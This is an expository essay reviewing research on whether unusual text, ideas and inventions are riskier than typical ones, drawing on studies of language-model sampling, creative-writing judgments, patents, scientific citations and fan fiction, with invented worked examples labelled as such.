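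The model fits phrases best when users can't see results, as with condolence cards. When they can see results, they may do much better at choosing phrases. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that learning from others can block learning altogether but can also pool information efficiently.

A small amount of new public evidence can reverse a cascade, because the agreement rests on so little information. So a cascade probably doesn't explain why a phrase has survived years of open criticism. The phrase might be good, or people might keep using it because everyone else does, a habit that gets harder to break the longer it lasts.

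Nobody can rerun history to see whether a different phrase would have become common, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts could run the same process several times with songs. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads in the group that didn't see these counts.

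Popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Better songs did better on average. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

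This partly supports raters who choose conventional answers mainly to avoid terrible ones. Great popularity was good evidence that a song wasn't terrible, though much weaker evidence that it was one of the best. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and critics also promote some products.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a harsher test, with 12,207 participants. The researchers reversed the popularity rankings, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best ones eventually regained their popularity. Listeners could judge a song by playing it, but readers of pension advice won't know for decades whether it was good, so good advice might not recover in the same way.

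### Easy to say and easy to learn

Some forms spread because they take less effort. The regular past tense of "bet" would be "betted", which repeats the t sound. Guerrero Montero and colleagues compared 19 verbs ending in t or d with 34 others and found that avoiding the repeated sound tends to matter more than following the regular pattern. A shorter form that everyone understands is a small improvement for the speaker and no worse for the listener.

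In other cases, words spread because they are easy to learn, even though they tell the listener less. Simon Kirby and colleagues showed this in a 2008 iterated-learning experiment, in which each person learned from the previous person's output. They taught volunteers made-up words for 27 pictures of moving coloured shapes, then tested each volunteer and taught the answers, mistakes included, to the next one. After ten volunteers the languages were much easier to learn, largely because a handful of words now covered all the pictures, so nobody could have used them to tell another person which picture to look at. When the researchers removed duplicate words before each handover, the languages became easier to learn in a more useful way, with parts of words standing for colour, shape or motion.

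An expression like "going forward" is overworked. It fits almost any sentence about the future, so it comes to mind easily, but it often adds nothing.

In his 1946 essay "Politics and the English Language", George Orwell complained that writers used ready-made phrases to save themselves the trouble of choosing words and working out what they meant. Some wrote "tow the line" instead of "toe the line", which he took as evidence that many writers no longer pictured their own metaphors. If he is right, a phrase can become common because it makes writing easier, whether or not it helps readers.

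Research on stock expressions, which linguists call formulaic language, suggests that readers benefit from them too. In a 2011 eye-tracking study, Anna Siyanova-Chanturia and colleagues found that people read phrases like "bride and groom" faster than reversed ones like "groom and bride", even though the words and meaning are the same. A rater can reasonably count faster reading as an advantage in instructions that someone has to follow in a hurry.

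But people read a phrase faster partly because it is common, so faster reading is poor evidence that the phrase became common by being good. If English speakers had settled on "groom and bride", they would presumably read that order faster now. The benefit comes from shared use, as with Lewis's conventions. Faster reading also doesn't fully answer Orwell, who cared about whether people were thinking. Someone can read "lessons will be learned" quickly without finding out which lessons are meant.

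### Widespread false answers

A false answer can spread because it sounds plausible and nobody suffers for believing it. For example, parents tell children that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis. It doesn't seem to, but many older people get arthritis anyway, so the warning often appears to come true.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans created TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether language models repeat such errors. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model they tested answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they had learned more thoroughly what people write, including the mistakes. The results confirm that a highly typical answer can be false, but they can't be used to estimate what share of common answers are false, because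 the researchers chose questions that would provoke this kind of error.

Those models are out of date, but later ones had the same weakness. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base model of GPT-4 was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that it improved greatly after RLHF. Training that included human ratings thus made the model less likely to repeat popular errors, although other parts of that training may have helped. Raters who know the right answer, or have time to look it up, can evidently reject a familiar wrong one. A rater who can't check may choose the false knuckle warning out of caution, because she has heard it before.

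## How much the quality of unusual and typical text varies

Three claims about unusual text are easy to confuse: that it is worse on average, that its quality varies more, and that more of it is very bad.

The invented scores below show how the claims differ. The first column gives raters' scores for 100 typical answers, from 1 (very bad) to 7 (excellent). The other columns show three ways that raters might score 100 unusual answers.

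| Score | Typical | Unusual, lower average | Unusual, wider spread | Unusual, longer downside tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In all three cases, 5 unusual answers in 100 are very bad and no typical ones are, so counting only the very bad answers wouldn't distinguish the cases, even though they call for different choices. If the average is lower, everyone should prefer typical answers. If the spread is wider, 20 of the unusual answers score 6 or 7, compared with 5 of the typical ones, so the choice depends on whether a rater cares more about getting a brilliant answer or avoiding a very bad one. In the last column, fewer unusual answers than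 typical ones score below 4, but some of them score much lower, so only a rater who particularly fears very bad answers has a reason to prefer typical ones.

Most studies measure averages, so they test only the first claim. Many also use a yes-or-no measure, such as whether an answer is correct, for which the average determines the spread. If 70 percent of answers are right, the variance must be 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A study needs at least three grades of outcome to show that unusual text is both more often brilliant and more often awful.

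### Unusual phrases in fiction

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) came close to such a study in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction and summarized each in one sentence. Then they asked a language model to write a passage of similar length from each summary, in the same author's style. OLMo wrote half of these passages, and the newer and larger OLMo-2 wrote the other half. Both models' training text is public.

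The researchers recruited 26 professional writers as judges through graduate writing programmes and a freelancing site. Three of them read each passage closely and marked whether each highlighted phrase made sense on its own, fitted the context and was novel. A phrase counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The writers made 8,618 of these annotations, including those from a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

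The researchers measured novelty separately, by how rare the wording is in the models' training text (2.6 trillion tokens for OLMo and 4.2 trillion for OLMo-2). For each word in a phrase, a program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training text and counts how often the word follows it. The result is a kind of average surprise, based on counts instead of a base model's predictions.

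This measure doesn't depend on the writers, which matters because they used "novel" mostly as praise. Only 5 percent of the phrases they marked as novel were also marked as not fitting the context. If the researchers had relied on the writers' idea of novelty, unusual phrases would have looked good almost by definition.

Writers were more likely to find a phrase creative if its wording was novel, and the odds rose by a factor of 1.96 with each standard deviation of novelty. But they still judged phrases in the most novel quarter to be not creative about 91 percent of the time.

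Most of the phrases counted in that figure didn't fail. The writers marked only 7 percent of the highlighted phrases as novel and 8 percent as not fitting the context, so the great majority were neither. A phrase such as "She closed the door" is neither creative nor a mistake. Some creative phrases had very ordinary wording, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", from one of the *New Yorker* passages. About a quarter of the creative phrases were less novel than average.

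A useful measure of the downside is how often a phrase didn't fit its context. In the *New Yorker* passages, novelty made no measurable difference to this. In text by the two models, novel phrases were less likely to fit. The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' fitted equations, for a typical writer judging a typical passage. "Very novel" means two standard deviations above the average.

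| Source | Creative, average novelty | Creative, very novel | Doesn't fit, average novelty | Doesn't fit, very novel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New Yorker* | 3.6% | 12.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| OLMo | 1.9% | 7.0% | 8.1% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 2.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

In OLMo-2's text, very novel phrases were more likely both to succeed and to fail, as the second and third claims predict. In the *New Yorker*, they were more likely to succeed but not to fail. The equation for creativity assumes that novelty helps equally in all three sources, so the pattern for the models is somewhat less certain than the table suggests. The analysis of fit also left out phrases that made no sense even on their own, which are presumably the worst failures, so it understates the downside of novelty.

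On these figures, moving from average to very novel wording raises the chance of a creative phrase by about 5 percentage points for either model, and the chance of a phrase that doesn't fit by 2 or 3 points. Unusual wording is therefore the better choice unless a misfit does roughly twice as much harm as a creative phrase does good. A misfit may not do that much harm in a short story, but it probably does in a condolence card, where these figures would support a rater's preference for typical wording.

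Raters usually judge a whole answer, though, rather than a single phrase. Suppose an answer contains 30 phrases, each with an independent 1.3 percent chance of not fitting. The chance that at least one doesn't fit is about a third, and it rises to 62 percent if the chance per phrase is 3.2 percent. If one absurd phrase ruins an answer, these small risks add up to a large one. If readers instead form a general impression, good and bad phrases partly cancel out, and long unusual answers will vary less in quality than short ones.

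### The phrase or the writer

The table also suggests that a phrase's source matters more than its novelty. OLMo's phrases of average novelty failed to fit at more than twice the rate of OLMo-2's very novel ones. Knowing which model wrote an answer would therefore often help a rater more than knowing how unusual the answer was.

The difference between people and models may come from how they arrive at an unusual word. The researchers sampled each word from OLMo and OLMo-2 at random, in proportion to its probability. An improbable word can therefore turn up by accident, and the model then has to continue the text as if the word were intended. A novelist usually has a reason for choosing an improbable word.

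The magazine's editors had also approved the *New Yorker* passages and may have removed the failures. But editing can make failures rare without making them equally rare in unusual and plain text. Suppose a novelist's draft has 100 unusual phrases, 30 of them failures, and 100 plain ones, 5 of them failures. If she and her editors cut 90% of the failures of each kind, 3 remain among 73 unusual phrases and about 0.5 among 95.5 plain ones, so failures are still about eight times as common among the unusual phrases.

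Editing odd and plain phrases equally strictly therefore can't remove the link between novelty and failure. Either editors check odd phrases much more strictly than plain ones, or good novelists seldom fail with odd phrases. Both seem plausible, and in both cases odd phrases have no downside because of the writer's skill or the editing. Preference pairs have neither that skill nor that editing, since raters mostly see unedited model output.

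The contrast is firm only for OLMo-2. For human text, the data are compatible with a small negative effect of novelty, about as large as the one in OLMo's text. The follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 points the same way but is inconclusive, because the writers marked only 43 of GPT-5's phrases and 12 of Claude's as not fitting. One of GPT-5's described a character who says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The odds of producing a creative phrase were also about half as high for each model as for the *New Yorker* authors.

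Ordinary raters may dislike ill-fitting phrases without disliking novelty itself. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count the ill-fitting and novel phrases in 450 pairs of texts that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing models, had voted on. The users tended to choose texts with fewer ill-fitting phrases. They also leaned slightly toward texts with more novel ones, though this could be chance. The evidence is weak because GPT-5 was bad at finding the phrases that the professional writers thought didn't fit.

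### Answers that are right or wrong

When questions have checkable answers, quality can be judged by correctness rather than taste. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared the probability models gave their own answers with whether those answers were correct. They used fairly small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and six sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and programming.

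Across a set of questions, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct, especially in models trained further after the base stage. The link was strongest in mathematics. On a test of following formatting instructions, base models' more probable answers were less likely to be correct, where text that breaks the rules can be the more natural continuation.

The cautious rater only compares answers to the same question, so this may not support her preference. Suppose one question is easy for a model, so that all its answers are fairly probable and 90 percent are right. Another is hard, so all its answers are improbable and 30 percent are right. Probability is then an excellent guide to which question the model is more likely to get right, but it may not help the rater choose between two answers to the hard question.

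Zenn and Geiping tested this case too, by drawing 32 answers to each question and checking whether the more probable ones were more often correct. The link was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the results centred on zero. Only the mathematics questions showed a positive link on average. If the same is true of the answers raters see, choosing the more typical of two answers would seldom improve the chance of picking a correct one.

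The more often a model got a question right, the more its probable answers tended to be correct, though with a lot of overlap. As with the jury theorem, agreement is misleading when a model mostly gets a question wrong, because its most probable answer may then be a popular mistake like Philadelphia.

Two features of the test probably weaken the link. First, the researchers used a setting that already favours likely words, so few of the 32 answers can have been very unusual, and even a useful measure can look useless when it varies so little. Second, the basic measure is the probability of the whole answer, which falls with every added word, whereas typicality is an average per token. A long correct derivation can therefore have a lower total probability than a short wrong one, despite a higher average per token.

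Zenn and Geiping also give a formula for what happens when engineers push a model toward its more probable answers. Let p be the probability of an answer, and replace it with pᵏ, scaled so that the probabilities still add up to 1. A k of 1 changes nothing, and a larger k favours answers that were already likely. For any one question,

rate of change of accuracy as k rises = covariance of correctness and log p

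The covariance is positive if the more probable answers to that question are more often right, negative if they are more often wrong, and zero if there is no link. Making a model more conventional therefore improves its accuracy on some questions and reduces it on others. The covariances for single questions centred on zero, so there is no reason to expect accuracy to improve overall.

Choosing the single most probable answer can be especially harmful. Suppose 40 percent of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right result, by 20 different routes that each have a probability of 2 percent, and another 5 percent reach a wrong result, always in the same words. The most probable text is then wrong, even though the right result is eight times as common. A majority vote among the model's answers would pick the right result. In the experiments, a simple majority vote usually did better than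 one that gave probable answers more weight.

In their conference abstract, Zenn and Geiping report that methods that search for the most probable answer often find answers that are more probable but less often correct. Methods that only favor probable answers often improve both probability and accuracy. In the full text, they conclude more cautiously that no method reliably beat ordinary low-temperature sampling across all the tests.

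These results all concern averages. The study grades answers only as right or wrong, so a slightly wrong dose and a tenfold overdose each count as one error. It therefore can't show whether improbable answers vary more in quality than probable ones, or whether their errors are worse.

### Quality at both ends of the scale

Researchers knew before today's assistants that text can be too probable as well as too improbable. Beam search, a method that keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends them, is known for producing repetitive text, and its translations get worse when it searches more widely. In 2020, Hugh Zhang, Daniel Duckworth and colleagues found that people's ratings of model-written text rose with its probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern they called the likelihood trap. The story ratings that Meister and colleagues collected fit the decline at high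 probability, since the worst stories were mostly too predictable.

Engineers usually make text less predictable by raising the temperature, a setting that shrinks the differences in probability between likely and unlikely words. In the condolence note, "loss" was 9,000 times as probable as "Sundays". Doubling the temperature takes the square root of that ratio, so "loss" becomes about 95 times as probable. A higher temperature has this effect at every word, whether or not an unusual choice would make sense there.

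In 2024, Max Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the usual hope that a higher temperature makes a model more original. They found that temperature was weakly related to novelty in stories by Llama 2, and more strongly related to incoherence.

Newer models show a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tried several methods meant to make them more creative. They measured novelty as the share of four-word sequences that don't occur in a large collection of text. The table gives changes from the unmodified models, averaged over several tests.

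| Method | Quality | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature × 1.5 | −15.4% | +10.7% |
| Temperature × 2 | −56.1% | +36.5% |
| Asking the model to alternate between free and critical thinking | −5.0% | +15.5% |
| Giving the model a persona | −12.6% | +8.3% |
| Min-p sampling | +11.7% | −16.3% |

Min-p sampling has the opposite effect to raising the temperature, because it excludes improbable words. At each step, it rules out every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's, here 5 percent. This raised quality, which supports the cautious rater's view that improbable words carry a risk.

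But how much quality falls as novelty rises depends heavily on the method. Asking for free and critical thinking produced more novelty than the smaller rise in temperature did, with a third of the loss in quality. This fits the difference between the novelists and OLMo. Quality falls faster when unusual words arrive by chance than when the model has some process for choosing them. At twice the normal temperature, much of the measured novelty may be nonsense, since a garbled four-word sequence is unlikely to occur in anyone's writing.

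Wang and colleagues also report "quality at tail", the average quality for the quarter of prompts where the wording of the prompt and of the models' answers is most unusual. It does not measure the share of very bad answers. For the unmodified models, quality in this quarter was only about 6 percent below the overall average, which is weak evidence for the first claim.

Such results may be circular. Wang and colleagues took their quality scores for creative writing from a reward model. If raters mark unusual text down simply because it is unusual, the reward model will also score it lower, and a reported loss of quality may be only a loss of typicality. This can hardly explain a fall of 56 percent, but it could account for part of the smaller falls.

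### More variety at little cost

Some methods make a model's answers much more varied with little or no loss in average quality. One is Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for mode collapse. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each, instead of asking for a single joke. For poems, stories and jokes, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

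Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the quality of the answers. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions that had the model reason first, or produce its answers over several turns, raised quality in the larger models. So a capable model can apparently produce less typical answers that are as good as its typical ones, at least by another model's ratings.

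Human raters judged only diversity. They rated how different the two answers in a pair were on a four-point scale, and the score for jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01. The 25.7 percent improvement in human evaluation scores that Zhang and colleagues mention is a gain in diversity. It doesn't measure whether people found the less typical jokes funnier, or how many of the jokes weren't funny at all.

Factual questions with many right answers give cleaner evidence. Zhang and colleagues asked 40 questions like "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers. A model asked in the ordinary way keeps naming California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, the models named many more of the possible answers, and nearly all their answers were still correct. Wyoming is an unusual answer but carries no extra risk, because the right answers are clearly defined and the model has learned them.

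Another test measured quality by how useful the text was for training. The researchers had models write 1,000 competition-style maths questions by each method, then trained smaller models on them. Averaged over several models and tests, the smaller models solved 37.5 percent of problems after training on questions from the best version of Verbalized Sampling, and 30.6 percent after training on those from ordinary prompts. Without this training, they solved 32.8 percent. The more varied questions were more useful as a set, but a few of them could have been useless, because one bad question in a thousand does little damage. A user gets only one answer, so a bad one matters more.

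Another approach is to combine a base model, whose text is varied but often poor, with the same model after training on ratings, whose text is better but more uniform. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that switches between the two while generating text, so that each produces some of the tokens. According to Yang, this gives a better combination of variety and quality than adjusting either model alone, for example by raising its temperature. If so, unusual base-model text is bad partly because the text around it is weak, and an unusual word can work well when the trained model continues from it.

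In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results for unusual answers. They trained a small model to write a short piece of advice for each prompt, which a second model reads before it answers. They rewarded the small model when the answers were good, different from one another and different from what the second model would normally write. The second model didn't change.

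On average, 22.8 of 64 answers to a prompt were novel, good and distinct from the rest. Two methods that trained the answering model directly averaged 16.4 and 7.6. With the same advice, four commercial models that played no part in the training gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, and average quality rose by 0.5 to 4.6 percent.

This counts against the first claim, at least for strong models with good guidance, but leaves the other two open. In the invented scores at the start, two of the three unusual sets had exactly the same average as the typical answers, but one of those two had far more answers at both extremes. Quality could have become more spread out here too, even though the average held steady as variety grew tenfold. Raters also mostly compare answers to ordinary prompts, where nobody has advised the model on how to be different and an odd answer is more likely to be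 an accident.

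## How new combinations fare in patents, research and popular culture

Raters judge an answer within minutes, and usually nobody records how it worked out for the person who asked. Patents and scientific papers leave a better record, because later inventors and scientists cite the work they build on. Researchers can count those citations over years, then compare unusual and conventional work by the average, the spread and both tails.

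### New combinations of technologies

Patent offices file each invention under one or more technical subclasses. In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Fleming (2001) treated these subclasses as the invention's components. He considered a combination familiar if inventors had used it often and recently, and he measured an invention's usefulness by how many later patents cited it.

New combinations were less useful on average. Their usefulness also varied more, which leaves room for both failures and breakthroughs. To separate these two results, Fleming needed a model in which the spread can change independently of the average. Citation counts naturally spread out as their average rises, so a comparison of raw spreads would mislead. In the model he used, called the negative binomial,

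variance = m + d × m²

where m is the average number of citations and d is the dispersion. If d is zero, every patent attracts citations at the same rate and only luck separates them. The larger d is, the more the patents differ in how much attention they attract. The model has one equation for m and another for d, so novelty can lower the first while raising the second.

Suppose familiar combinations average 10 citations with a d of 1. The model predicts that 9 percent of them get no citations and 0.9 percent get 50 or more. If new combinations average 8 citations with a d of 2, 24 percent get none and 1.4 percent get 50 or more. These numbers are invented, but they show how new combinations can do worse on average and still produce more of the greatest successes. A familiar combination is the safer choice for someone who needs a single invention to work.

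Familiar components lowered risk less than familiar combinations did. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, inventions made from familiar components were more useful on average but no more predictable. "So sorry for your Sundays" likewise contains only ordinary words, and the risk comes from combining them. Fleming also found that a combination became less useful as inventors kept using it, much as a stock metaphor wears out.

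Later studies also find a wider spread of outcomes, but they don't always find the same average. Verhoeven and colleagues (2016) also considered whether a patent drew on sources that its class had never cited before. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) reports that the patents they classed as novel varied more in citations and were more likely to be highly cited.

A new combination may also contain no new idea. Kaplan and Vakili (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, studied patents on fullerenes and carbon nanotubes, two forms of carbon. They used a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together to identify the patents that introduced a new group. These patents tended to come from a narrow search within one area. Patents that combined distant areas received more citations but were less likely to start a new topic.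 Under 1 percent of patents both started a topic and became an economic breakthrough. Looking only at new combinations may therefore miss many new ideas, as a measure of unusual wording does.

### First pairings of journals

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured the novelty of scientific papers from their reference lists. They looked for pairs of journals in each list that no paper since 1980 had cited together. They scored each new pair between 0 and 1, with a score close to 0 if scientists tended to cite both journals alongside the same other journals, and 1 if the two had no such neighbours in common. A paper's novelty was the sum of these scores.

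One of the papers they scored was by Peter Klein and colleagues, who discovered in 2001 how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, affects the control of genes. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, and their combined score of 6.89 put the paper in the top 1 percent of its field for novelty. The discovery led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

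Wang and colleagues applied the measure to about 660,000 articles from 2001 and counted their citations over 15 years. About 89 percent of the articles made no new pairing. The researchers called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1 percent of its field, and moderately novel if it made at least one new pairing but scored lower. They adjusted for the field, the number of authors and references, and whether the authors worked in different countries.

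In a 2016 summary for VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, they reported that dispersion was 15 percent higher for highly novel papers than for papers with no new pairings, and that the odds of being among the most-cited 1 percent were 40 percent higher. In the published version, which adds a year of citations and uses a slightly different set of articles, the figures are 18 and 57 percent.

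The effects are smaller than such percentages suggest. For papers that average 10 citations with a d of 1, an 18 percent increase in d raises the standard deviation only from 10.5 to 11.3. The table converts the published results into chances, starting from a conventional paper with a 10 percent chance of being in the least-cited tenth of its field and the same chance of being in the most-cited tenth.

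| Type of paper | Least-cited tenth | Middle | Most-cited tenth | Most-cited 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new pairings | 10.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Moderately novel | 9.5% | 80.0% | 10.6% | 1.1% |
| Highly novel | 11.1% | 77.5% | 11.4% | 1.6% |

Highly novel papers were more common among both the most and the least cited, as the second and third claims about unusual answers predict. But only about one extra paper in a hundred landed in the bottom tenth, and the estimate is imprecise, since the odds of landing there could be anywhere from 3 to 28 percent higher. Moderately novel papers were slightly less likely than conventional ones to end up at the bottom and slightly more likely to reach the top. Highly novel papers also received about 16 percent more citations on average, so the first claim fails here, although it held for Fleming's patents. Wang and colleagues mention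 an earlier study by Azoulay and colleagues (2012) that found fewer citations for papers with unusual combinations of medical subject terms, so whether novel papers get more or fewer citations may depend on how novelty is measured.

The wider spread held in the natural sciences and engineering but not reliably in the social sciences or the humanities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their index's poor coverage of those fields. Even so, the result is harder to apply to essays and stories.

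Citations are also a poor measure of harm. A paper can't have fewer than zero, and a paper with zero has mostly wasted its authors' time. Citation counts have no equivalent of a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer, which can injure someone the same day. A paper may also collect many citations because it is fashionable or because many people are refuting it. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes a test by Fontana and colleagues (2020) on 230,000 physics papers. Two common measures of novelty, one based on first-time combinations and one on unusual journal pairs, mostly identified interdisciplinary work and had no strong link with papers that won Nobel Prizes.

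### Failures that leave no record

Nearly all of these studies look only at patented inventions and papers that journals accepted. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, published in a journal in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans tried to estimate how much leaving out the failures matters. They tracked which chemicals appeared together in about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. "Repeat" papers linked only chemicals that earlier papers had linked. "New" papers linked known chemicals for the first time, and "jump" papers introduced a previously unreported chemical.

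Repeat papers averaged 8.38 citations, new papers 11.00 and jump papers 12.90. Citations also varied more for the rarer strategies. The averages leave out projects that never produced a paper, so they don't establish that a scientist who wanted citations and didn't mind risk should always choose the jump strategy.

Suppose 80 percent of repeat projects lead to a paper. If failed projects count as zero citations, repeat projects average 6.7 citations. Jump projects match that average if 52 percent of them lead to a paper. If only 40 percent do, their average falls to 5.2, and a repeat project is the better choice even for someone with no risk aversion.

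To be worth choosing for its citations, a jump project must generally succeed at least 65 percent as often as a repeat project, and a new project at least 76 percent as often. Foster and colleagues thought such success rates unlikely and concluded that the extra citations don't justify the risk. They may be right, but they had no data on failed projects, so their conclusion depends on a guess about the failure rate. They suggest that scientists take such risks in the hope of exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 scientific prizes had introduced new chemicals more often than the typical author.

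Researchers can partly fill this gap for patents because patent offices keep records of rejected applications. In *Risky Recombinations*, Ferguson and Carnabuci use European records of both granted and rejected applications. They argue that an application spanning several technologies has to be better than a narrower one to get approval. Broad patents are more influential partly because examiners have rejected more of the weak ones. In Stanford GSB's *Why Do Some Innovations Stick?*, Ferguson concludes that studies have overstated the benefits of combining different kinds of knowledge.

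An unusual answer is probably riskier than these records of published work suggest, because raters mostly see unedited model output, where an odd combination may be an accident of sampling.

### Mostly familiar, with something new

If a little novelty helps and a lot is risky, the best work may combine a conventional base with a few unusual elements. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers and scored each pair of journals in a paper's reference list by how common the pairing was compared with chance. They used the median score to judge whether a paper was conventional overall, and the tenth percentile, toward the unusual end, to judge whether it contained unusual pairings. Papers that were highly conventional overall but also contained unusual pairings were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited.

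Uzzi and colleagues counted rare pairings as unusual, while Wang and colleagues counted only pairings nobody had made before. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) treats these as two approaches to measuring novelty. The rating studies' measure of typicality is closer to Uzzi's, since a base model gives a rare phrase a low probability whether or not anyone has used it before.

Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015) suggest that mixing familiar combinations with unusual ones works because new ideas are hard to absorb and explain, and that creative people mix them deliberately for this reason. In *Recombinant Search*, Bardhi and Callander (2026) reach a similar result from a mathematical model of research, in which the best strategy at the frontier is to pair a familiar idea from one field with a novel idea from another.

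A condolence card can do the same: "So sorry for your loss. I loved hearing about your Sundays with him." The first sentence makes clear what kind of message it is, so the second can be personal without confusing the reader. If a rater sees only a stock phrase and a baffling one, her choice of the stock phrase is weak evidence of how she would judge this version.

Studies of popular music also find that songs do better when they are somewhat different from others. In 2017, Noah Askin and Michael Mauskapf compared the musical features of nearly 27,000 songs from the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. Songs that sounded too much like others were less likely to reach the top, and moderately different ones did best. Jonah Berger and Grant Packard reported in 2018 that songs were more popular when their lyrics were less typical of their genre, though the link was weaker in pop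 and dance music.

The chart study has the same problem as the studies of published papers. It includes only songs that had already become hits, so it leaves out experimental songs that almost nobody liked. It can show that moderately unusual hits climb higher than conventional ones, but not that moderately unusual songs are more likely to become hits.

Fan fiction avoids much of this problem, because websites publish whatever people upload. In *Sameness Attracts, Novelty Disturbs, but Outliers Flourish in Fanfiction Online*, Jing, DeDeo and Ahn (2019) analysed 609,812 stories of 500 to 1,500 words from Archive of Our Own, where fans write about characters from films, books and television. The stories are free and have almost no advertising. The researchers compared each story only with recent or earlier ones about the same fictional world. They measured novelty by how far a story's vocabulary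 was from the average and, separately, by how far its mix of topics was.

The least novel stories were the most popular, whether the researchers counted visits, comments, bookmarks or "kudos", the site's version of likes. Popularity fell almost steadily as novelty rose, and moderately novel stories had no advantage. A few of the most novel stories were still extremely popular. One story with a very high novelty score consists of the sentence "I am groot" repeated 437 times and is told by Groot, a tree-like Marvel character with a very small vocabulary.

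This is the best evidence here for the cautious rater, because it includes unsuccessful stories and covers ordinary readers of ordinary writing. But Jing and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the popularity counts, which gives the greatest successes less weight. Two stories with 10 and 1,000 kudos have an ordinary average of 505, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 100. Novel stories could therefore score lower on this measure even if they earned as many kudos in total. Fan fiction readers may also prefer the familiar more strongly than other readers do, since they come to read more about characters they already love.

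A story's popularity also depends on both whether people open it and whether they like it after reading. A later version of the study, *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online*, separates the two and finds that familiar stories attract more readers, while novelty adds to the enjoyment of those who do read. A rater has to read both answers, so the attraction of the familiar should affect her less than it affects someone browsing an archive, though the difference may be small if she only skims them.

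### Reviewers' marks and later results

Scientists who review grant proposals, like raters, have to compare unusual and conventional work without knowing how it will turn out. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) tested how they respond by running a real grant competition at an American medical school. They assigned reviewers to proposals at random and collected 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its pairs of medical subject terms that had never appeared together in the published literature.

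Reviewers in the experiment gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) quotes the researchers' interpretation that the pattern fits "biases associated with boundedly rational evaluation of new ideas", meaning that reviewers with limited time and knowledge may misjudge what they haven't seen before. But the experiment didn't compare the scores with what the projects later achieved. If highly novel projects fail more often, a lower score may be accurate.

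Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (2022), a study of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They used a measure of novelty like that of Uzzi and colleagues. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. Being conventional overall helped even more, with a gap of 16.3 points. Reviewers didn't disagree more about novel manuscripts, and the more novel manuscripts later received more citations.

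The two results may be compatible. A reviewer reading a proposal has to guess whether an unusual idea will succeed, while one reading a manuscript can check the results. The defence of raters predicts that reviewers will be cautious when the outcome is uncertain and less so once the evidence is available. But the studies also differ in their fields, their measures of novelty and what was at stake, so the comparison is only suggestive. Scientists may also polish a novel manuscript more carefully before sending it to *Cell*.

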